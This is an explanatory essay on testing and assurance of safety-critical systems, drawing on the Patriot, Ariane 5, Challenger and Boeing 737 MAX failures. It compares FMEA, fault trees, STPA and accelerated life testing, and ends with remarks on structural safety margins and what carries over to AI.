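# Testing safety-critical systems until their failure modes are understood, and what carries over to AI

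## Faults, failures and what assurance claims

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, infusion pumps, railway signals and driverless cars. Engineers cannot wait for accidents to show whether a design is safe, so they test it, analyse how its parts could break, duplicate vital components, have it independently reviewed and restrict its early operation. AI developers and governments have recently begun to ask how much of this practice applies to AI models, whose makers do not design their behaviour part by part.

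Before a system is first used, engineers in all of these fields have to ask what would justify letting people depend on it. Assurance is the work of answering that question. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a system as assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. An assurance claim therefore specifies a harm and a limit on how often it will occur. Improving a system is not enough to support such a claim, because a developer can halve the system's failures without knowing how many remain.

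People often depend on things without justification. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as accepted dependence, and notes that people may accept dependence without thinking, or unwillingly when they have no alternative. Dependability, which engineers aim for, also requires the trust to be justified. The paper defines it as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted".

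### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in a component, design or requirement that can cause a failure. An error is the incorrect internal state that a fault produces, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure is an event in which the system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it, and many errors disappear before they affect anything outside the system. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

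A missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War shows the whole chain. The American Patriot system tracked an incoming missile by calculating a "range gate", the patch of sky where its radar should look next. The calculation needed the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and then converted to a 24-bit number, losing a little precision. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the clock was wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour, which moved the gate by about 7 metres. After about 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, and the target fell outside the gate. After 100 hours it was 687 metres. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. It did not engage an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

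The fault here was the imprecise conversion, which was in the software from the start. The error was the inaccurate time, and the inaccuracy grew from the moment the crew switched the system on. For most of the first day the system did not fail, because the gate was off centre but still caught the target. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, which removed the error but not the fault.

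The fault had also mattered much less in the role the army first intended for the Patriot, because the shift grew with both running time and target speed. The designers had expected the system to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stood in one place for days and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound.

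### Random failures and systematic faults

Some failures come from physical wear or breakage, such as a seized bearing or a cracked solder joint, and occur at a different time in each copy of the product. Engineers call these random failures, and the standard defence is a spare. If two units each have a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given flight, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

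A systematic fault lies in the design or the requirements, so every copy has it. A spare of the same design gives no protection against the fault, because any condition that makes the first unit fail will also make the second fail.

The maiden flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 demonstrated this. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Their hardware and software were identical. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a routine inherited from Ariane 4, which both units were still running although it did useful work only before lift-off. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a value related to that speed grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit number. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same in the next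 data cycle, at most 72 milliseconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

Neither unit was broken. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such exception, which is sensible when the cause is a random hardware failure and a healthy spare is available. The Board traced this requirement to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

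### Reliability and safety, verification and validation

Reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A system can have either one without the other. A train that halts whenever its equipment fails may be unreliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby use it as their example of a safe failure. An aircraft in flight cannot halt, so aviation has to get much of its safety through reliability.

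In the opposite case, a component does exactly what its designers asked and causes a disaster. MCAS, an automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor reading was false and the software acted on it as designed. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the crashes as an egregious example of bad requirements, because nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and dangers of a single faulty sensor.

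A system can go wrong because it doesn't meet its specification or because the specification is wrong for how the system will really be used. Verification checks for the first problem, and validation checks for the second. In principle, engineers can verify a system with complete accuracy because the system and its specification are both definite. They can't validate a specification as completely, because they have to compare it with the real world.

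The supplier of Ariane 5's inertial units tested them rigorously, in some respects under harsher conditions than the new rocket would impose. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' requirements, so no test used it. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier service on Ariane 4, had validated the equipment for use on Ariane 5. A ground test with simulated signals from the predicted trajectory would have exposed the problem.

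### Failure rates

For random failures engineers can put numbers on reliability. The simplest model assumes that a working part has the same chance of failing in the next hour however old it is. That chance is the failure rate, written λ. Let R(t) be the probability that the part is still working at time t. In a short interval dt, R falls by λR dt, and the function that behaves this way is R(t) = e^(−λt). So:

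P(failure by time t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

When λt is small, the result is very nearly λt itself.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, gives an example with two parts. A backup part fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and its failure goes unnoticed until mechanics check it, which they do every 1,000 hours. The failure rate multiplied by the time between checks, λt, is 0.004, so the probability that the backup has failed by the time of the check is 1 − e^(−0.004), or about 0.00399. The main part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both together is about 10⁻⁹ per flight.

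The model leaves out early failures from bad manufacture and late ones from wear, both of which change the failure rate as a part ages. It fits systematic faults even less well. The Patriot's software would lose track of a Scud once it had been running for roughly 20 hours, rather than having a small chance of losing one in any given hour. For a design fault, a failure rate can only describe how often a particular pattern of use triggers the fault, and a new use can change that rate suddenly.

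### How severity sets the target

How rare a failure must be depends on its effects. The FAA uses the term "failure condition" for the situation that one or more failures put an aircraft in. It sorts these conditions into five classes and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
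| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, comes from a rough calculation by British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for all system-related catastrophes together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft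 built under it have had an acceptable record in service, but it warns that the figure is not a goal for accident rates.

The verbal standard is that a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, or 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁹ hours. Under the exponential model, a condition exactly at the numerical limit has a 14 per cent chance of occurring at least once in the smaller fleet and a 78 per cent chance in the larger one. A design that only just meets the numerical limit therefore falls short of the verbal standard for the most successful aircraft types.

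Meeting the numerical limit is not enough. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The chance that the main and backup parts in the calculation both fail is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, well under the limit. The FAA still lists the combination as non-compliant, because the chance that the backup has already failed unnoticed may not exceed one in a thousand. Checking the backup every 250 hours would satisfy that rule. The extra rules protect against mistakes in the estimates, since the combined figure is right only if the failure rates are accurate and the failures are independent.

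### The traditional process and the place of testing

Bloomfield and Rushby give a simplified, eight-step version of the process for putting targets and definitions into practice. An autopilot can serve as an example.

1. Environment: engineers describe the world in which the system will work, including the airframe, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often they fail.
2. System requirements: they state what the system must achieve in that world, such as holding altitude within a given range, and leave open how it will do so.
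3. Hazard analysis: they search for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Safety requirements: they set limits on the system's behaviour and on acceptable failure rates, and demand layers of defence.
5. Requirements validation: they check that the safety requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own, as when a fire suppression system fails, so the work goes round again until it settles.
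6. System specification: they describe how the system will work, and send any new danger they notice back to the earlier steps.
7. Verification: they build the system and establish that specification and implementation satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Safety case: they assemble a structured argument, backed by evidence, on which someone can decide whether to allow operation.

Testing happens mainly at step 7, alongside code review and automated analysis of the program. Prototypes and simulations also help find hazards at step 3, and the FAA asks for ground, flight or simulator tests where analysts need to confirm the effects of a failure. All the results become evidence at step 8.

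Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of step 7, although the industry's verification methods are fairly elementary. They attribute all the accidents to failures in step 5, and often in earlier steps too. This broad judgement depends partly on how the cases are classified, since almost any design mistake can count as a missing requirement, but Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX fit the pattern. If they are right, more testing against the same specification would have prevented few of these accidents. Tests help with validation only when their conditions come from real use, as they would have in the missing trajectory test for Ariane 5.

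AI will make some of these steps harder. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult because engineers lack detailed knowledge of how a machine-learned component produces its behaviour. With a general-purpose model, even step 1 is difficult, because the developer does not know in which systems and surroundings other people will use it.

### A maxim to examine

One rule for safety-critical systems is that engineers should keep testing until they understand a system's failure modes, the particular ways it can fail, and only then put it into operation. The rule sounds sensible, and the Ariane 5 launch supports it, because engineers launched the rocket with a failure mode they had not found but could have found on the ground.

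Taken literally, though, the rule requires more than testing can deliver. For simple equipment, the FAA accepts that exhaustive tests can reveal the mistakes in a design. For highly integrated systems, it considers such testing impractical or even impossible because nobody can determine all the states they might enter. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support the levels of confidence that critical systems need, although they observe that the press and the public say "they didn't test it enough" after every major failure. Engineers must therefore get part of their understanding of failure modes from analyzing the design.

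The Patriot case raises doubts about the words "understand" and "only then". Two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Its engineers confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. In the meantime, Patriot crews received a message warning of "very long run times", with no figure attached. The project office knew that the system lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent, which the Israeli figure would put at 20 hours by simple proportion. Army officials understood the mechanism, but GAO found that they had not used the data to calculate this limit. Withdrawing the battery until the new software arrived would not have been safe either, because it would have intercepted nothing. An instruction to restart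 the computer every few hours would have let the crews keep operating with the fault still in place.

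## What it means to understand a failure mode

As the Patriot case shows, explaining a failure is only part of understanding it. If "test until the failure modes are understood" is to be a usable rule, a reviewer needs conditions to check, and five seem necessary:

1. Mechanism: engineers can describe the steps that lead from the fault to the failure.
2. Reproduction: they can make the failure happen on demand, on a test rig, in a simulator or in the real system.
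3. Bounds: they can say, with figures, in which conditions it happens and in which it does not.
4. Effects: they have traced what it does to the rest of the system, including the people who operate it.
5. Remedy: they have shown by testing that some change removes the failure or stops it from causing harm.

Reproducing a failure guards against explanations that are plausible but wrong. The Patriot crews didn't know the bounds of the conditions under which their system would fail. The effects of a failure matter because a local failure can spread, as the shutdown of Ariane 5's inertial units did. A remedy needs its own test because it can miss the real cause or introduce a new hazard.

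These conditions may look too strict. Engineers won't melt a reactor core to study how it melts, so they have to reproduce the steps separately, on parts or in simulation, and accept some doubt about how the steps combine. They can also contain a failure without understanding it. A thick enough wall around a test stand will stop the fragments of an exploding engine, whatever caused the explosion. Relying on containment can be reasonable, but confidence in safety then depends entirely on the wall. The conditions also apply to one failure mode at a time, so a system whose known failure modes all meet them may still have undiscovered ones.

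### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had leaked through. On earlier flights, gas had eaten into some of the rings (erosion) and sometimes leaked past them (blow-by). In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had persuaded itself to keep flying.

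On one earlier flight, an O-ring had eroded to a depth of a third of its radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". But the O-rings were not designed to erode at all. Feynman compared the erosion to a beam in a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge's design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, and the uncracked part of the beam is not a safety factor.

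NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion. The modellers calculated the heat at the point where a jet of gas struck the ring, and assumed that the loss of rubber varied as the 0.58 power of that heat. They got the exponent by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the fitted value and others were half of it, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. The strength of the jet was unpredictable too, because it depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty. Blow-by also showed that a ring could fail to seal with little or no erosion.

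NASA knew part of the mechanism and had measured the damage. Its experiment had made a ring fail, but by cutting it instead of exposing it to hot gas. NASA could not put bounds on the erosion, which appeared on some flights and in some joints but not in others, and nobody could explain why it would not go deeper next time. The air at Challenger's launch was about 2 °C, colder than at any earlier shuttle launch, and cold rubber springs back into a gap slowly. NASA also had no tested remedy. Its reviewers repeatedly accepted the erosion because previous flights had survived it.

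Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines. Turbine blades in a fuel pump were cracking. The original rule cleared a part to run for half the time that two samples had run without failure, and under the FAA practice NASA had adopted, a crack counts as a failure. NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds (converted to full power), which was when the earliest crack was found. But the last inspection without a crack had been at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have formed any time in between, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150. The original rule would have set a limit of roughly half NASA's figure. Engineers eventually changed the shape of the blades, treated the surface and added insulation, and then saw no more cracks.

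Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121, or 1 in 24, had failed. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. For the main engines, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300, and the managers above them put it at 1 in 100,000.

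The engineers did not need to understand every failure mode to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100, because a record of past failures is enough to give a rough rate. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 needed other support, and they had none. Feynman argued that if failures were that rare, NASA would have seen an unbroken run of good flights. Instead, it had seen near failures. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions before it ended in 2011.

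### One sensor and two crashes

NASA knew about the O-ring problem but misjudged it. Boeing's 737 MAX is a case for examining how engineers find such problems in a design before it flies, and investigators have published much of Boeing's own analysis.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. A vane on each side of the 737's nose measures this angle. The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle exceeded a threshold. If the pilots countered it with their electric trim switches and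 the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The two flight computers alternated between flights, and the active one used only the vane on its own side. In October 2018 mechanics fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry. On the next flight MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew switched off the electric trim, and they landed safely. A different crew took off the following morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times, the pilots did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after one vane read 59 degrees higher than the other, killing 157 people.

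### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, works upwards from the parts. Analysts list every component, write down each way it can fail, and trace the effect on the equipment around it and then on the whole system. They note how anyone would detect the failure, rate its severity and decide what to change. A simplified version for one vane might begin like this:

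| How the vane fails | What the computer receives | Effect on the aircraft | What the crew notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal | No valid angle | MCAS stays off, provided the computer rejects the missing signal | Perhaps a fault message |
| Reads far too high | A steep angle that is not real | With flaps up, MCAS pushes the nose down repeatedly | A vibrating control column (the stall warning), conflicting speeds and altitudes, a heavy column |
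| Reads far too low | A shallow angle | MCAS does not act near a real stall | Little, and the stall warning may come late |

The second row alone shows that one broken part can make the aircraft dive. KNKT concluded that an FMEA could have identified such single-point failures in MCAS.

But the result depends heavily on what the analyst writes in the third column. An analyst who assumes that pilots will promptly re-trim the aircraft may describe the same row as a moderate increase in workload. The method also considers failures one at a time, so it can miss two harmless failures that become deadly when they happen together. And it starts from parts that break, so a mistaken requirement may never appear in the table.

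### Fault trees

A fault tree works downwards from an unwanted event. Analysts ask what could cause the event, then what could cause each cause, until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. Here is a small tree with illustrative figures:

- The crew loses control after MCAS pushes the nose down without good reason. This needs both of the following (AND):
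  - MCAS issues a false command. Either of these is enough (OR):
    - the active vane reads far too high: 10⁻⁶ per flight hour
    - the flight computer issues the command through a fault of its own: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour
  - The crew does not stop the movement in time: probability *p*

For rare events, the probabilities under an OR gate very nearly add up, which gives 1.001 × 10⁻⁶. Those under an AND gate multiply if the events are independent. So:

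P(loss of control per flight hour) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ × *p*

If *p*, the chance that the crew fails to recover, is one in a thousand, the result is 10⁻⁹, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition. But two of the three flights on which a false reading set off MCAS crashed. Three flights are far too few to measure *p*, but setting it to two-thirds gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 700 times the limit, with the same equipment. KNKT notes that standard safety assessments leave human error out of the probabilities, even though they often count on the crew to deal with a failure. In this tree, leaving it out amounts to setting *p* to zero.

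The tree also shows how much a second vane would reduce the risk. If MCAS acted only when both vanes read high, and the vanes failed independently, the chance of both giving false readings in the same hour would be 10⁻¹². But if one false reading in a thousand came from a cause that affected both vanes, such as the same mistake in the same repair shop, the chance would be about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times higher.

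Independence is also a problem in Boeing's actual assessment of MCAS. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" in the normal range of flight conditions and "hazardous" in a wider range that aircraft seldom enter. Guidance for combining a failure with a rare flight condition requires the two to be independent. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) questions whether they are in this case. The doubt is reasonable because MCAS pushes the nose down, which can itself carry the aircraft out of the normal range. Multiplying the two probabilities would then understate the danger.

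Even the failure rates at the bottom of a fault tree can be badly wrong. The *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 guide by Leveson and Thomas, describes how a maker of lithium-ion aircraft batteries expected a cell to vent gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and Thomas also object that both older methods treat accidents as the result of failures, although some accidents happen when every component works as specified. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The leg sensors meant to signal touchdown also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched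 down so softly in a crosswind that the switches detecting weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers therefore stayed locked, as designed. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, increased engine power, and the aircraft accelerated off the runway and into an embankment.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Analysts state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For MCAS, one hazard is that the nose drops further than the crew can correct.
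2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to what, and with what feedback. MCAS commands the stabiliser and gets its feedback from one vane. The pilots command the stabiliser too, and can switch off the electric trim. Controllers can also be managers or regulators, so analysts can apply the method to whole organisations, including AI developers.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some particular context.
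4. They work out scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The MCAS command to lower the nose gives an example of each:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | MCAS does not lower the nose when the aircraft nears a stall in manual flight |
| Given | MCAS lowers the nose when the aircraft is flying at a normal angle |
| Wrong time or order | MCAS lowers the nose again before the pilots have finished re-trimming |
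| Too long or too short | MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser past the point where the pilots can hold the nose up with the control column |

Each entry should name the controller, the type of action, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters most, because engineers would never include a command in a system if it were always unsafe.

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why MCAS would lower the nose at a normal angle. One scenario is that the vane reads high and the computer has no other reading to compare it with. The analysts also ask why the pilots might leave the electric trim on while MCAS is working against them. KNKT's findings include several reasons. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. The stabiliser moved in bursts, unlike the continuous runaway that pilots had trained for, and the noise of the stall warning could drown out the sound of the trim wheel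 turning.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work when it is needed. An analyst who followed this advice could not have removed the MCAS entries by assuming that pilots would cope. The wrong-order and too-long entries also lead directly to design requirements that MCAS act only once and stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft.

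STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show that a condition is rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and engineers with a long list of scenarios still have to decide which ones matter. The claim, made for STPA, that older methods cannot identify design errors is also too strong. An analyst who started a fault tree with "engines shut down too early" could have traced the failure to the Mars lander's leg sensors by asking what else might trigger them, a question that STPA includes in its procedure.

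### What the investigations found about Boeing's assessment

Boeing assessed the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation and classed it as "major" for normal flight. At that level, the standard process required neither an FMEA nor a fault tree. KNKT put the failure rate of the vanes on the MAX fleet at roughly one per million hours, based on a single failure, and older 737s had a lower rate. Both rates are well below the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major condition, so meeting the limit did not require a second vane. The limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷, and KNKT argued that with a hazardous rating, Boeing should not have relied on one sensor.

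Boeing based the rating on assumptions it took from FAA guidance. It assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that they would easily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the column, promptly re-trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds when MCAS first activated, but he didn't use the electric trim until the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds. At the second activation, he used it after eight seconds.

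Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the false vane reading that would trigger MCAS, so the test pilots faced none of the warnings that reading would also cause. On the real flights, the control column shook and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

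Boeing also changed the design during development. At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2, so two uncorrected activations could take the stabiliser to its stop. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change, and its rating stayed the same. KNKT found that Boeing had simulated an unwanted activation only up to 0.6 degrees. It also found that Boeing had not updated the stabiliser's safety assessment, so FAA specialists may not have known about the new limit.

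Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would cancel each movement in turn. This untested assumption kept the severity rating low, and the low rating removed the requirement for analyses that might have cast doubt on it.

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months showed that the regulatory system itself was broken. It also blames production pressure, a lack of openness at Boeing and weak FAA oversight. Only the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the NTSB's narrower finding supports part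 of it, because the assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance that still applied to other aircraft.

The Ethiopian Airlines crash shows why a remedy needs testing. Nine days after the earlier Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. Flight data indicate that the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS lowered the nose once more.

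Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both vanes, acts once for each steep-angle event and stops while the pilots still have enough control of the nose. According to the FAA's account of the review (2020), an analysis of the whole system also found an extremely unlikely flight computer failure that neither crash had revealed. This failure would again have required pilots to react quickly, so Boeing added a monitor to detect and stop it. The FAA reviewed data from more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. By then, the five conditions for understanding were reasonably well met for a false reading from one vane.

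### Criticisms of the methods

Many teams rank the rows of an FMEA by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and sometimes difficulty of detection. The arithmetic is dubious because the scores express only an order. Suppose a rare catastrophe scores 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, while a common nuisance scores 2 and 3. The products are 4 and 6, so the nuisance ranks first. If the team labels its four levels of severity 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, the products become 1,000 and 30, and the order reverses even though the risks are the same. It is still fair to use the scores to decide what to work on first, provided nobody treats a low product as proof of safety. The FAA avoids multiplication by setting a maximum probability for each level of severity, but this approach depends on getting the severity right, as it did with MCAS.

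All three methods also depend on the imagination of the analysts. Leveson and Thomas answer that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but the proof doesn't cover the contexts, which people still have to think of. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps. Boeing's engineers had thought of repeated activations and dismissed them, so imagination was not the whole problem there. A prompt for more scenarios would not have corrected that judgement, but a simulator session with all the warnings sounding might have.

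The evidence on which method works best is thin. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. However, they helped to develop STPA, and their handbook gives no figures. In one controlled experiment, 21 bachelor's and master's students applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. They found more software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a case study of a collision-avoidance system for cars, in which the two methods gave broadly similar results. This is only one case, but it does not fit the claim that STPA always finds far more.

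In a thesis with the same title as the slides, Lopes Rose applied STPA to the 737 MAX systems involved in the crashes and found that it helped to question assumptions about pilots and to trace circular causes. Leveson supervised the thesis, and Lopes Rose already knew how the aircraft had crashed, so the work is better evidence that STPA can describe the problem than that analysts would have found it in advance. Experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA have also studied the method in a project that the FAA sponsored. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (VanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) presents that project, which, like the thesis, closely involved one of the handbook's authors. A stronger test would give experienced teams the same unfinished design and equal time, assign them different methods, and compare the problems they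 listed with those that later turned up in testing and service.

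## Testing to failure, safety margins and representative test articles

Engineers can use analysis to predict how a part may break, but they usually have to load a real specimen to learn when it will.

In a proof test, engineers apply a set load to a specimen, which passes if it survives undamaged. A maker of gas cylinders can test every cylinder this way before selling it and discard those that fail. Passing shows that the specimen was strong enough when tested, but not how close it came to breaking or how long it will last.

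In a test to destruction, engineers raise the load until the specimen breaks. They learn where, how and at what load it breaks, and can compare this with their calculations. The test ruins the specimen, so engineers have to apply the result to other copies that they haven't broken.

An accelerated life test compresses years of wear into days or weeks. Engineers either repeat the normal loads more often than they occur in service, or make conditions harsher. The test can show how long a part will last and what wears out first, provided the part wears in the same way as it would in service.

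### Limit load and ultimate load

The limit load of a large aircraft is the highest load its designers expect in service, and the ultimate load is 1.5 times that. Under American and European rules, the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for three seconds without breaking. In a hard pull-up, the limit load for a large airliner is 2.5 times its weight. The wings of a 300-tonne aircraft must therefore support a limit load of 750 tonnes and an ultimate load of 1,125 tonnes.

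The safety factor of 1.5 allows for unexpectedly high loads, weaker-than-average material and mistakes in the calculations. It dates from the 1930s and is based more on experience than on theory.

In January 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 test airframe upwards until they broke. By then the tips had risen more than 7 metres and the load had reached 154 per cent of the limit load. The margin over the requirement was:

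1.54 / 1.50 − 1 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent

A much larger margin would have meant that the wings were heavier than they needed to be. In February 2006 Airbus did the same test on its A380, and the wing broke between the two engines at about 145 per cent:

1.45 / 1.50 − 1 = −0.033, or 3.3 per cent too weak

The wing had still carried far more than any load Airbus expected in service. But the calculations had overestimated its strength by a few per cent, which used up some of the margin meant for other surprises. Airbus added about 30 kg of reinforcement, and the regulators accepted calculations for the strengthened wing without asking Airbus to break a second one. Relying on calculations was reasonable for a small local change, because Airbus could correct its model with measurements from the test, but it would not have been reasonable for a new wing.

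Repeated loads can start cracks in metal and make them grow, even when each load is much too small to break the part. Engineers call this fatigue. They need life tests to measure it, because breaking a wing once does not show how tens of thousands of smaller loads would affect it.

### Speeding up wear

Many of the processes that wear out electronics are chemical, and they run faster when hot. The Arrhenius model gives the acceleration factor, AF, which is how many hours of normal use one hour of hot testing represents:

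AF = e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier the process must overcome, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Suppose a chip runs at 55 °C (328 K), the test oven is at 125 °C (398 K), and E is 0.7 electronvolts. Then E/k is about 8,120, 1/T₁ − 1/T₂ is 0.000536, and AF is e^4.36, or about 78. A 1,000-hour test therefore represents about 78,000 hours of use, almost nine years.

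The result is very sensitive to E. If the true value is 0.5, AF falls to 22 and the same test represents only two and a half years. Each failure mechanism has its own activation energy, so the calculation applies to one mechanism at a time.

Accelerated testing assumes that the higher stress triggers the same failure mechanism as normal use. Heat can break this assumption by causing failures that would never happen in service, such as a plastic part softening. Engineers then underestimate the product's life, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous. Heat can also prevent failures that would happen in service. A hot, dry oven drives out moisture, so chips that would corrode in a humid room may pass the test.

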